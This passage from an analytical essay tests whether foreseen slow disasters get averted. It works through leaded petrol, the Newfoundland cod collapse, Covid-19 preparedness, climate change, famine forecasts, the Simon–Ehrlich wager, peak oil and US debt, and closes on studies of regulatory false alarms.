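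The American phase-out began in the 1970s because new cars needed catalytic converters to meet limits on smog, and lead ruins converters. Patterson's work had little to do with it. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now favoured unleaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency also restricted lead on health grounds, and won in an appeals court when manufacturers sued. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%, closely following the amount of lead in petrol.

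Other countries took much longer. In 2002, when the UN began a campaign against leaded petrol, 117 countries still used it, according to the news site Health Policy Watch. Algeria was the last to stop selling it for cars, in July 2021, almost 97 years after the refinery deaths. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes how lead persists in soils and sediments. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

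Michael McFarland and colleagues, in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022), estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, mostly from petrol. That is 2.6 points each on average, and almost 6 for people born in the late 1960s. Such a loss is hard to notice in one person, which helps explain why the exposure went on for so long. UNEP has said that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. It also estimated the economic gain at $2.44 trillion, but ScienceAlert reports that this figure came from a 2010 study, so it is dated.

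Leaded petrol belongs among the ignored warnings. A defender of Adams could call it a success because people did fix the problem, but by that standard any harm that eventually stops would be a success, even if it lasted for three generations.

### Newfoundland cod

For about a century before 1950, boats off Newfoundland and Labrador caught some 250,000 tonnes of northern cod a year without obvious damage to the stock. Then large foreign trawlers arrived. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a paper for the Canadian parliament, reports that the catch reached 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and fell to 139,000 in 1978. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. This gave its government, which had just seen one collapse, most of the power it needed to prevent another.

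The plan was to let boats take about 16% of the catchable fish each year, which required knowing how many fish there were. Government scientists estimated the stock from their own research trawls and from the catch rates of commercial trawlers. The commercial catch rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, partly because the fleet was getting more efficient. The research survey always gave a lower estimate. The scientists usually settled on a figure about halfway between the two, and later concluded that they had given the commercial figures too much weight, as three of them, Baird, Bishop and Murphy, explain in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*.

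In 1987 scientists put the cod stock at about 1.5 million tonnes. They later decided that it had been only roughly 900,000 tonnes, about 60% of their estimate. The catch limit from 1984 to 1988 was around 266,000 tonnes a year, which was 18% of the original estimate, close to the target, but 30% of the revised one.

Fishermen in small boats near the shore were the first to notice something wrong. Their catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986, and they blamed the trawlers. Their association paid biologists at Memorial University in Newfoundland to check the official figures, and the biologists concluded that there were far fewer cod than the government thought. George Winters, a scientist in the fisheries department, reached the same conclusion in an internal paper that year. Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich report in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information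 control?* that the department dismissed the biologists' review as superficial, and that a scientist who later chaired its advisory committee recalled, "It was easy for us to discount it". Yet the same committee had admitted in 1986 that it had been overestimating the stock for years.

Early in 1989, with more data and a better method, the scientists calculated that the catch limit should be 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister set it at 235,000 to "minimize job losses". The independent Northern Cod Review Panel criticised the scientists for understating the risk of relying on short and unreliable data. In March 1990 it also called for an urgent cut in fishing. The minister refused to lower that year's limit any further because of the hardship this would cause.

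The scientists then made it easier to put off the cuts. They calculated that fishing at the target rate would allow a catch of 100,000 tonnes in 1991, but advised that fishing didn't need to fall to that rate that year. The committee of officials and industry representatives therefore never considered 100,000. The minister set the limit at 190,000, and the boats caught only about 150,000.

By mid-1992 between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes of spawning cod remained, down from about 400,000 four years earlier and 1.6 million in the early 1960s. On 2 July the government announced a two-year closure of the fishery, but it stayed closed for 32 years, apart from limited inshore fishing. About 30,000 people lost their jobs almost at once, the largest layoff in Canadian history according to *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026), and some fishing communities emptied.

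Overfishing may be only part of the explanation. The sea was unusually cold, and stocks of capelin, the small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. In the model that government scientists use today, deaths from causes other than fishing peaked around 1992–94 at a rate that would kill about 92% of adult cod in a year (Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat, *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026*, 2026). If that estimate is right, a limit of 125,000 tonnes in 1989 might not have saved the fishery. But it would have left more cod to live through the cold years, and probably shortened the recovery.

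The spawning stock has grown to about 542,000 tonnes, and the scientists give a 70% probability that it is in the "healthy" zone. In June 2026 the government raised the commercial limit from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes (Government of Canada, *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026). But the scientists have lowered the threshold for "healthy" over successive assessments, and they caution that the stock's status has improved more than the quantity of fish alone would justify.

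The campaign group Oceana Canada accuses the government of overstating the recovery. Its *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* puts the total catch under the new limit, including foreign and recreational fishing, at more than 65,000 tonnes. The government's scientists estimate that with a catch of roughly that size, the spawning stock has a 44% chance of shrinking by 2029, compared with 21% if nobody fished. The government is again accepting some risk for the sake of jobs, but there are far more fish than in 1991. Two neighbouring stocks have not recovered. Cod in the northern Gulf of St Lawrence remain in the critical zone, and those off Newfoundland's south coast are at their lowest level on record, according to Fagan's *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (2026).

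### Covid-19

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board published *A World at Risk*. The World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up this panel of political leaders and health experts after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The panel warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy, and that the world was not prepared. The first known Covid-19 patients in Wuhan fell ill about three months later.

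Epidemiologists had expected another pandemic for decades before Covid-19, and the SARS outbreak of 2003 had shown what a new coronavirus could do. Covid-19 reached most of the world within three months, which is too fast to count as a slow-moving disaster. But governments had years beforehand to build laboratories, store masks and plan for mass testing, so Adams' law ought to apply to that preparation, even if it doesn't apply to the outbreak.

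Nobody could say when a pandemic would come, so a government could spend money preparing for one and see no benefit. In 2009, France had more than a billion masks in store as it prepared for swine flu. It had prepared for the right kind of danger, but the pandemic turned out to be mild, and critics attacked the health minister for overspending. Later governments drew the wrong lesson, and by early 2020 the state had only about 117 million masks left.

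A country that reports an outbreak early may also lose trade and visitors, while most of the benefit goes to others. Police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning his colleagues, and Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January 2020. WHO declared an international emergency ten days later. Most Western governments still took more than a month to impose serious measures. Taiwan and South Korea, which had suffered earlier coronavirus outbreaks, were quicker.

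The Global Health Security Index, which American health researchers and the Economist Intelligence Unit published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on how well prepared they were, with an average of 40 out of 100. The United States came first, Britain second and New Zealand 35th. WHO later estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, for 2020 and 2021. By its estimates, the United States had about 140 a year per 100,000 people and Britain had 109, while New Zealand had fewer deaths than normal.

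Some early studies found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index reported more Covid-19 deaths. The comparison was unfair, because these countries tend to have older populations and count deaths more completely. After Jorge Ledesma and colleagues corrected for both in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality* (2023), better-prepared countries had lower excess mortality. The United States still did much worse than its first-place ranking would suggest. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), a study of 177 countries, found that infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another, but found no such link with the index. The index mostly measured a country's capacity to respond, but leaders may not use that capacity or people may not cooperate.

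WHO estimated 14.8 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, almost three times the 5.4 million Covid-19 deaths that countries had reported. WHO's estimate was well below the panel's figure of 50 to 80 million, but that figure was for a disease as deadly as the 1918 influenza.

The vaccines were a success. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, the first volunteer received a trial vaccine in March, and Britain approved one for general use in December. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, took about four years. Governments saved time by paying for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Researchers also drew on years of work on SARS and MERS, a related disease, so some people had acted on the earlier warnings.

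Estimates of the lives saved by Covid-19 vaccines differ widely. Oliver Watson and colleagues, in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022), estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in a single year. John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated only 2.5 million between 2020 and 2024, mainly because they assumed a lower death toll without vaccines. Even the lower figure is large, but the vaccines reduced the harm from a disaster that had already started. By official counts, about 1.5 million people had died of Covid-19 before the vaccines arrived.

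Governments have since tried to do better. In May 2025, according to WHO, its members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty. Countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. Poorer countries want guarantees of access because they were the last to get Covid-19 vaccines.

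Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the pandemic treaty's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. They now aim for May 2027, a date they reaffirmed in WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). In September, delegates still disagreed about which pathogens the annex should cover and what a country must do when it detects one. Some saw no reason to rush, given the stakes, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. That month, one of the treaty's original negotiators warned against losing momentum, in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). After two weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen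 über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Once the annex is ready, sixty countries must ratify the treaty before it takes effect.

### Climate change

In 1965 scientists advising President Lyndon Johnson warned that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels might cause marked changes in the climate by 2000. The only remedy they discussed was to scatter reflective particles over the sea, and they did not suggest burning less fuel. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The UN's climate panel still gave 3°C as its best estimate in 2021.

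In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun. A few days later, a conference in Toronto called for countries to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. Emissions rose by about a third instead. More than half of all carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have occurred since 1990, after these warnings.

Oil companies also foresaw global warming. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran et al., 2023) found that most projections by the company's own scientists between 1977 and 2003 were accurate. In public, the company emphasised how uncertain the science was.

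But deception can't be the main reason for the delay, because governments had good advice of their own. Fossil fuels supplied more than four-fifths of the world's energy, and in 1990 there was no cheap replacement for most of them. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, while the benefits go to everyone, and mostly to people who are not yet voting. By Sunstein's figures, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate, unlike the ozone treaty, would have cost the United States far more than it gained, with costs of $325 billion and benefits of $12 billion. Those figures are out of date, since clean energy is now far cheaper and economists expect more damage from warming, but they help to explain why the United States led the way on ozone and never ratified Kyoto.

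Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, barely changed from 2024. They grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the latest *Emissions Gap Report*. UNEP's annual report compares emissions with what governments have promised.

In October 2026 UNEP projected 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries kept all their pledges, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). When countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the world was heading for about 4°C, according to Dawn. It had already warmed by about 1°C by then, so the warming expected between 2015 and 2100 has fallen from about 3°C to 1.8°C, or by two-fifths.

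On a favourable reading, people are avoiding the worst of the danger. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and UNEP sees evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, according to the summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Forecasters underestimated how fast people would build clean energy, which is the sort of error Schubert had in mind.

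The improvement may be smaller than it looks, however. Some older projections assumed a growth in coal use that might never have happened, in which case its absence doesn't count as warming averted. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) records a drop from 3.1°C to 2.8°C since the 2024 report, but part of that drop comes from changes of method. The projection under current policies did not improve in 2026. The 4°C figure was a warning in Schubert's sense, not a prediction, so it can't show that forecasters were too gloomy.

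On an unfavourable reading, people saw climate change coming for sixty years and serious damage is happening anyway. UNEP now considers it unavoidable that warming will exceed 1.5°C, the more ambitious limit in the Paris Agreement. In its best remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C before falling. The later cooling would not restore what had already been lost. Emissions in that scenario drop by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but current pledges would cut them by 11–15%. At least 70% of coral reefs would die at 1.5°C, and 99% at 2°C. The "collapse of habitability" has already begun on some low-lying islands, according to a UN report that Health Policy Watch covered in September 2026.

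Both readings are correct, because the world has done much more than nothing about climate change but much less than it needed to do to prevent the harm. As a test of Adams' law, climate change so far counts as a case of reduced harm, though most of the outcome is still undecided. Adams expected people to scrub the atmosphere if they had to. Trees already absorb a good deal of carbon dioxide, but by a 2024 count newer methods, such as machines that filter it from the air, removed only about 1.3 million tonnes a year, roughly what the world now emits in twelve minutes.

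### Where the responses broke down

| | Visibility | Incentive | Cost of acting | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Poor until the 1960s, because the industry ran the research | Sellers profited, and the public bore the harm | Low | Hardly needed, since any country could ban it |
| Cod | Poor until 1988, good from 1989 | Ministers feared immediate job losses | High for Newfoundland | Minor, though foreign boats added to the catch |
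| Covid-19 | Danger known, date unknown | Little reward for preparing or for early reporting | Low compared with the losses | Needed for early reporting and for sharing vaccines |
| Climate change | Good since the 1980s | Producers and present voters gain from delay | High at first, now much lower | The main obstacle, along with cost |

With leaded petrol and cod, whether people saw the disaster coming depended on who did the measuring. Adams treated such foresight as something that simply happens. Ethyl paid for most of the research on its own product. The Canadian department that counted the cod also answered to a minister who had to face the fishermen, which is why Hutchings and his co-authors wanted independent scientists to do the work. Researchers with no stake in the results would have seen both dangers years earlier.

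Incentives were a problem in all four cases, even when the remedy was cheap. Leaded petrol was probably the easiest of these dangers to fix, yet the world took almost a century to get rid of it. With leaded petrol and smoking, companies profited while others suffered, but the people who benefit from delay can also be harmed by it. In the cod fishery, many of the trawler crews and plant workers whose jobs the Canadian government protected in 1989 were out of work by 1992.

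## Predictions of famine, oil shortage and debt crisis set against what happened

Apart from nuclear war, Adams' original examples were famine, the end of oil and an American debt crisis. The famines that forecasters expected in the 1970s did not come, partly because plant breeders had worked to prevent them. American oil output fell for almost forty years, much as a geologist had predicted, and then rose to a record. The American debt has kept growing since Adams dismissed the danger, though it has not yet caused a crisis.

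### Malthus and Ehrlich

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. He argued that an unchecked population doubles about every 25 years, while farmers can at best add a fixed amount to the harvest in the same time. After 200 years there would be 256 times as many people but only nine times as much food. Malthus concluded that something must always hold the population down, either "positive" checks that raise the death rate, such as hunger, disease or war, or "preventive" checks that lower the birth rate, such as late marriage, celibacy or contraception, though he disapproved of contraception.

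Malthus expected constant pressure on the food supply, which would keep the poor miserable unless they had fewer children. Popular versions of his theory, including Adams', omit such preventive checks and present it as a prediction of one great future famine. Because Malthus gave no date for a disaster, his theory is a poor test of Adams' law.

*Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), written by a historian of Rome for ACOUP, accepts Malthus's logic but rejects his premises. Malthus wrote at the start of Britain's demographic transition, in which death rates fall long before birth rates do. The population grows fast in between, and he took this growth to be normal. Earlier populations had grown so slowly that a plague, an invasion or a better farming method usually arrived before they reached the limit of their land.

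The American biologist Paul Ehrlich did give dates. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) he wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", whatever emergency programmes governments might start. He expected the world's death rate to rise substantially, and he doubted that India could feed 200 million more people by 1980. In Schubert's terms this was a prediction, not a warning, because Ehrlich had considered how governments might respond and expected the response to fail, which makes it a fairer test of forecasters than most famous alarms.

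Estimates of famine deaths are rough, but they show a clear decline since the mid-twentieth century. Famines killed some 15 to 20 million people in the 1940s, and the Chinese famine of 1959–61 alone killed at least 15 million, perhaps two or three times as many. The world total was three to four million in the 1970s and between one and two million in the 1980s. It was probably between one and three million in each of the next two decades, and under a million in the 2010s. War has brought famine back in the 2020s, in Sudan and Gaza.

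Ehrlich later pointed to the far larger number of people, mostly small children, who die of malnutrition and the diseases it makes worse. But such deaths were already common in 1968, and the overall death rate fell, though he had predicted it would rise. India added about 175 million people by 1980 and fed them with much less imported grain than before.

### Why the famines did not come

Part of the answer is the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice through poorer countries from the 1960s. It began with a programme that the Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government set up in 1943. Traditional wheat is tall and topples over when farmers give it enough fertiliser to produce heavy ears. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder, crossed it with a short Japanese variety whose stem could carry the weight. He roughly halved the breeding time by growing two generations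 a year in different parts of Mexico. In 1960 the Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up an institute in the Philippines to do similar work on rice.

India's monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966, and the country relied on American grain. In 1966 it bought 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed, and its government guaranteed farmers a price for the crop. The wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. This response was already under way when Ehrlich's book came out in 1968, the year an American official coined the term "Green Revolution", and Ehrlich badly underestimated it. He also praised a proposal to stop sending food to countries that were supposedly beyond saving, including India. If Washington had followed this advice, his forecast might have helped cause the famine he predicted.

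The new varieties needed artificial fertiliser, which chemists developed partly in response to a warning. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes predicted a shortage of wheat by the 1930s unless chemists learned to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. Fritz Haber managed the crucial step about ten years later. Germany helped to pay for the factories because it needed explosives, but this case still fits Adams' law better than Malthus's prediction does.

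Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated in *Assessing the Impact of the Green Revolution, 1960 to 2000* (2003) that without the breeders' new crop varieties, people in developing countries would have had about 13% fewer calories each in 2000. Food would have been more expensive, and farmers elsewhere would have grown more of it. The shortfall would have done serious harm, but it probably would not have been the catastrophe Ehrlich described.

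World crop yields have tripled in six decades, according to Our World in Data (2025), a British publisher of statistics. The world's population grew about two and a half times over the same period, so most of the extra food came from better use of existing farmland.

The other reason is that people had fewer children. Women had about 5 children on average in the late 1960s and have between 2 and 2.5 today. According to ACOUP, the population should peak later this century at around 10.5 billion, and farmers can already grow enough food for that many people. Most parents had smaller families because more of their children survived, girls stayed in school longer and people moved to towns, not because they were trying to prevent a famine.

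Governments did promote birth control, sometimes brutally. India sterilised millions of people during its state of emergency in 1975–77, many of them under pressure or by force. China introduced its one-child policy around 1980, after a milder campaign and social change had already cut the birth rate by about half. Fear of overpopulation was one motive in both countries, so the alarm itself did harm.

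The threat of famine in the 1970s was averted, but how large it was is uncertain. India was in real danger and people acted, but births fell mostly as a lucky side effect of other changes. The case is stronger evidence that forecasters can be too gloomy than that humanity averts the disasters it foresees, because Ehrlich expected hundreds of millions of deaths and famines killed about five million people in twenty years.

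### Simon's price mechanism

The economist Julian Simon, Ehrlich's best-known opponent, argued that such escapes were to be expected because a growing population would make resources cheaper in the long run. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight* lists four ways people respond: they use less of it, look for new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle. The new mines and inventions remain after the shortage passes, so the price can end up lower than before. Telephone companies, for example, replaced much of their copper wire with glass fibre, which carries far more calls.

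No one in this account has to foresee a disaster, because a miner only needs to know today's price. Foresight can help, since traders who expect a shortage hold back stocks, which raises the price early. But shortages that people solve by reacting to prices are weak support for Adams' law, which is about disasters people see coming.

Simon's market mechanism fails when a harm has no price. A company that released CFCs, lead or carbon dioxide did not pay for the damage, so it had no reason to release less as the damage grew. Governments can create a price, as the United States did with its sulphur allowances, but this requires political action, whereas Simon relied on the market. In the Indian state of Punjab, one of the centres of the Green Revolution, farmers pay nothing for groundwater or the electricity to pump it, and the water table has been falling for decades.

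A high price can worsen a shortage if nobody owns the resource. When wild fish become scarce and expensive, fishermen have more reason to catch the last of them. High prices also help only people who can pay them. Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that the Bengal famine of 1943 happened without an exceptional shortage of food. Prices rose faster than rural labourers' wages, and the labourers starved.

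### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

In 1980 Simon bet Ehrlich that any raw materials Ehrlich chose would become cheaper, after inflation, by any date he chose more than a year away. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On 29 September 1980 they bought, on paper, $1,000 worth of metal, $200 of each. If the same metals cost more after inflation ten years later, Simon would pay them the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's group would pay him.

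The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper after adjusting for inflation. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. This was the difference between the basket's price, still about $1,000, and the almost $1,580 it would have cost if it had kept up with inflation. Prices had therefore fallen by 36% in real terms, not by the 58% that the size of the cheque might suggest.

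Simon was also lucky with the dates. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) reran the bet for every ten-year window between 1900 and 2008, and Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them. The window starting in 1980 was among Ehrlich's 15 worst. Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010) reports a similar exercise by the investor Paul Kedrosky, in which Simon won most of the bets that began in the 1980s and Ehrlich won most of those that began in the 1990s.

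HumanProgress, a project of the libertarian Cato Institute, extended the data to 2019 and compared the metals with American workers' hourly pay instead of consumer prices. Simon would then have won slightly more than half the time. The original contract had a war clause, so HumanProgress also tried excluding years in which the United States was at war, and Simon did better still.

| Rerun | Bets | Prices compared with | Result |
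|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues, ten-year bets | 99 | Consumer prices | Ehrlich wins 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues, 25-year bets | 84 | Consumer prices | Ehrlich wins 59.5% |
| Kedrosky, bets starting in the 1980s | 10 | Consumer prices | Simon wins 8 |
| Kedrosky, bets starting in the 1990s | 10 | Consumer prices | Ehrlich wins 6 |
| HumanProgress, all years | 110 | Hourly pay | Simon wins 54.2% |
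| HumanProgress, without war years | 73 | Hourly pay | Simon wins 69.9% |

Both of HumanProgress's changes favour Simon. Pay rises as the economy becomes more productive, so a worker can need fewer hours to earn the price of a metal even when the metal has become harder to find. Hours of work are a good measure of living standards, but the two men didn't bet on them. The war clause cancelled the bet only if the country was at war around the settlement date, but HumanProgress counted more than a third of the years since 1910 as war years.

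The figures from Kiel and colleagues are weaker evidence than 99 separate bets would be, because the windows overlap. A single boom in the 2000s helped Ehrlich in many of them. His average gain was 10.5% in their 2009 draft, which stopped at 2007, and 12.8% with one more year of data. The whole period contains only about ten separate decades, and Simon won five of them, and the century as a whole, in an earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite.

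One decade of prices is therefore weak evidence about scarcity. Prices depend on recessions, wars and cartels as well as on how much is in the ground. The tin producers' cartel, for example, collapsed in 1985. A bet that starts when prices are unusually high, as they were in 1980, favours whoever expects a fall. The same caution applies to Adams, because he wrote when the American deficit was shrinking and oil output was booming.

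The wager was also a poor test of whether disaster was coming, because a 13% rise in metal prices over ten years is not a catastrophe. Ehrlich would have won many of the reruns in decades when famine deaths were falling.

Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a second bet, on whether 15 trends would get worse between 1994 and 2004. They included temperature, carbon dioxide, tropical forest and farmland per person. Simon refused because these trends were not themselves measures of human welfare. He compared the offer to betting on the condition of a running track when he had predicted the athletes' times. By one later count he would have lost 11 of the 15. The economist Bryan Caplan discusses that study in *Truth Serum*, on Bet On It, and reports that Simon does better when the bets run to more recent years. Simon had a point about farmland, since people need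 less of it when yields rise. His objection is weaker for carbon dioxide, which does harm that its emitters mostly don't pay for.

### Oil

In 1956 the Shell geologist Marion King Hubbert predicted when American oil output would start to fall. Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, reasoned that the output of a finite resource must rise from zero, peak and return to zero, and that the area under this curve is all the oil that drillers will ever extract. In the version of the model that he developed later, yearly output is

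*P* = *kQ*(1 − *Q*/*U*)

where *Q* is the oil extracted so far, *U* is the total that will ever be extracted and *k* is a growth rate. Output peaks when half the oil is gone. The total matters less to the date than one might think. In 1956 Hubbert used estimates of 150 and 200 billion barrels, and the extra third delayed the peak by only about five years.

Using the higher estimate, Hubbert expected output to peak in 1970 at 8.2 million barrels a day. It peaked in November 1970 at 10 million, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*. The date made Hubbert famous, and few people cared that he had underestimated the amount, as IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking* points out.

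American output then fell until 2008, apart from a brief recovery when Alaskan oil arrived, according to Resilience's *M. King Hubbert and the future of peak oil*. By then it was about half its peak. Drillers reversed the decline by combining horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks shale with high-pressure fluid. High prices made this worthwhile, as Simon would have expected. The federal government had also paid for research on shale after the oil crises of the 1970s, so some of the response was deliberate.

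US crude oil output reached a record 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, according to *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. Hubbert's curve described the oil that drillers could profitably reach with the methods of his time. He treated that total as fixed, but it grew with prices and technology.

Hubbert's forecast for the world was less accurate. He expected global oil output to peak around 1995 at 40 billion barrels a year, according to *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy*. The world produced about 25 billion barrels that year, and output was still growing thirty years later. One reason the forecast was wrong is that the price shocks of the 1970s led people to use less oil.

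Oil can still run short, as it did in 2026 when fighting closed the Strait of Hormuz. In May, Middle Eastern producers had to shut down 10.9 million barrels a day of output, according to EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). The international oil price averaged $114 a barrel in September, up from $69 in 2025. American drillers responded, but in October EIA expected them to add only about 0.2 million barrels a day over the whole year. Simon's mechanism takes years to work, so it can't replace that much oil in a few months.

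Adams wrote that the world "was supposed to run out of oil by now", but Hubbert predicted only that production would peak and then decline slowly. He was right about the oil he knew of but wrong about how people would respond, which supports the claim that forecasters are too gloomy. The end of oil was closer to a false alarm than a catastrophe, because rising prices would have given people decades to adapt. Burning the extra oil produced in response also adds to global warming, a harm that the oil price mostly leaves out.

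### The American debt

Adams cited the shrinking deficit as his evidence on debt. The deficit is what the government borrows in one year, and the debt is everything it owes. The American government borrowed about $1.1 trillion in 2012 and $680 billion in 2013, so its deficit fell by more than a third while its debt grew by hundreds of billions of dollars.

Economists usually compare debt with GDP, the country's yearly output, because a growing debt is easier to carry if the economy grows faster. Federal debt held by the public was about 72% of GDP in 2013. By the end of September 2026 it was about 100%, or $32.3 trillion, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026). The ratio was higher only in 1945 and 1946. Interest on this debt almost tripled in five years to about $1.1 trillion, according to the *Financial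 Audit* by GAO, Congress's audit office.

Congress's budget office, CBO (2026), projected in February that the debt would reach 120% of GDP in 2036 if the laws stayed the same. A simple formula explains most of the increase:

yearly change in debt ratio ≈ primary deficit + (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio

CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) puts the primary deficit, which excludes interest, at 2.6% of GDP for 2026. Its figures imply an average interest rate of about 3.3% and GDP growth of about 3.9% a year, including inflation. With debt at about 100% of GDP, the ratio of debt to GDP rises by 2.6 + (3.3 − 3.9) = 2 percentage points a year, or about 20 in a decade.

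CBO projects that U.S. debt will be 175% of GDP in 2056 (American Action Forum, *CBO Projects Troubling Long Term Budget Outlook*). If interest rates were one percentage point higher, it would be 222% (Ma, 2026, *Here's how much worse U.S. debt could get as Treasury yields surge*). By September 2026, the government's borrowing costs had reached their highest level in two decades.

The United States grew out of its debt after 1946, when the debt fell from 106% of GDP to about a quarter by the mid-1970s, but the government was then running much smaller deficits. Doing so again would require growth of 5–6% a year, which CBO's director thinks is "probably not plausible" (Ma, 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). Without that growth, reducing the debt ratio would require higher taxes or lower spending.

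None of this proves that a crisis is coming. Japan's government has owed more than twice the country's GDP for years without defaulting, and nobody knows how much debt is too much for the United States. The predicted collapse has not happened, but people haven't fixed the problem, so the case is still undecided. Adams' law is failing so far by the minimum standard from the smoking debate, which is that the problem is "not getting worse".

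The main Social Security pension fund is due to run out in the early 2030s. Pensions would then fall by roughly a quarter unless Congress changed the law. Politicians have known about this for decades. The last time the fund was about to run out, in 1983, Congress acted with only months to spare.

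## Studies that count many alarms at once

Adams picked examples that fitted his law, and the failures described above are no fairer a sample. Several researchers have tried to be more systematic by compiling long lists of warnings and judging each by the same rules. Two of these lists seem to contradict each other. One team examined 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four as false. Another examined 26 environmental alarms and concluded that every forecast had been wrong. Both lists include acid rain and the ozone layer, so the teams weren't simply looking at different dangers.

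### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Under the precautionary principle, governments act against a serious possible harm before scientists are certain of it. Critics object that this leads to needless rules about harmless things. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tested this objection against the critics' own examples in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the 88 cases they found came from a handful of works.

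They define a regulatory false positive as a case in which authorities suspected a risk and took measures against it, but later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning a probability of at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. A ban or a warning label counts as a measure, but a decision to do more research doesn't. To judge the evidence, the team relied first on international bodies such as WHO, then on national agencies, and on journal articles if neither had reviewed the question.

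Hansen and Tickner updated the study for the European Environment Agency in 2013 and listed a verdict on every case:

| Verdict | Cases | Share (rounded) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | 32% | Loss of ozone |
| Undecided | 32 | 36% | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No regulation followed | 11 | 13% | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | 8% | Nuclear power |
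| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | 7% | Nitrites in bacon |
| False positive | 4 | 5% | Saccharin |

The American swine flu programme, which prepared for a pandemic that never came, did the most harm of the four false positives. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus that resembled the one of 1918, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. One adviser suggested storing the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but the advisory committee never really discussed the idea. About 40 million people had been vaccinated by December, when officials stopped the programme because of 107 reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal.

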